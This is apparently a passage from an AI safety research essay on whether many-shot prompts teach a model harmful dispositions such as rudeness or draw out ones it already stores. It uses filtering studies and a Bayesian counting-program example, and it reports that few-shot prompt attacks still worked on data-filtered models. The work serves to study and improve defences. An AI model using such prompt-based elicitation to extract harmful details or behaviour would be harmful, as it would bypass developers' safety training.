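Levine and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in programming. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they solved a few problems and improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. One model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The two groups differ in more than their exposure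 to code, because scanning errors in the historical text also make it much less efficient to learn from.

Dispositions such as rudeness should be easier to teach, because the model already knows the words. Rathi and Radford found something similar when they fine-tuned their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The version trained with medical tokens removed knew very little about medicine, yet it refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did.

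O'Brien and colleagues also tested prompts on models that other researchers had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. Prompts with a few examples still worked as attacks on these models, and the models were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a propensity such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge. They didn't measure how many examples the filtered and unfiltered models needed, so this isn't yet the comparison of 40 examples with 200.

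If they are right, the control will be least informative for dispositions, which are the main target of preference tuning. For example, a model never exposed to rudeness might learn it from 45 examples. A tuned model might then need 40, only five fewer, even if its old rudeness were intact.

Many harmful answers depend on both knowledge and a disposition to use it, and the two can have different origins. If a long prompt leads a tuned model to give correct technical details that the prompt neither contains nor implies, the model must have stored them, but the disposition to give them could have come from the prompt's examples. Similarly, answering a new question as a narcissist would requires knowledge of what narcissists are like, but the model may never have been disposed to answer that way before the prompt.

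### A mixture with nothing rude in storage

The mixture formula can be exactly right about a model's replies whatever the model stores, as a simple program shows. The program chooses between polite and rude replies by counting. It starts as if it had already seen one rude reply and 99 polite ones, and it adds each reply in the prompt to the count. After n rude replies in a row, the chance that the next is rude is

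(1 + n) / (100 + n).

This is 1% with no examples, 29% after 40, 50% after 98 and 67% after 200. The program stores only two numbers, so it has no hidden rude character for the examples to bring back.

The program's probabilities are nevertheless identical to those of a Bayesian mixture. The mixture contains many possible sources of replies, each with its own fixed rate of rudeness q, and these rates have the probability density 99(1 − q)⁹⁸. The sources that are rude more than half the time start with a combined weight of 2⁻⁹⁹, or about one in 630 billion billion billion. After 98 rude replies, Bayes' rule raises that weight to exactly one half. The mixture gives the correct probability for every reply, but the program stores only the two counts, so an engineer who opened it would find no rude sources to delete.

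A language model is far more complicated than this program, and it may recall a given behaviour, learn it from the prompt, or do some of both. The difference matters when developers choose a defence. If a prompt can teach a disposition, filtering the pretraining data or distilling the model into new weights may not stop a long prompt from producing it. Training on long transcripts, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, could still work, because it changes how the model responds to the examples in the prompt.
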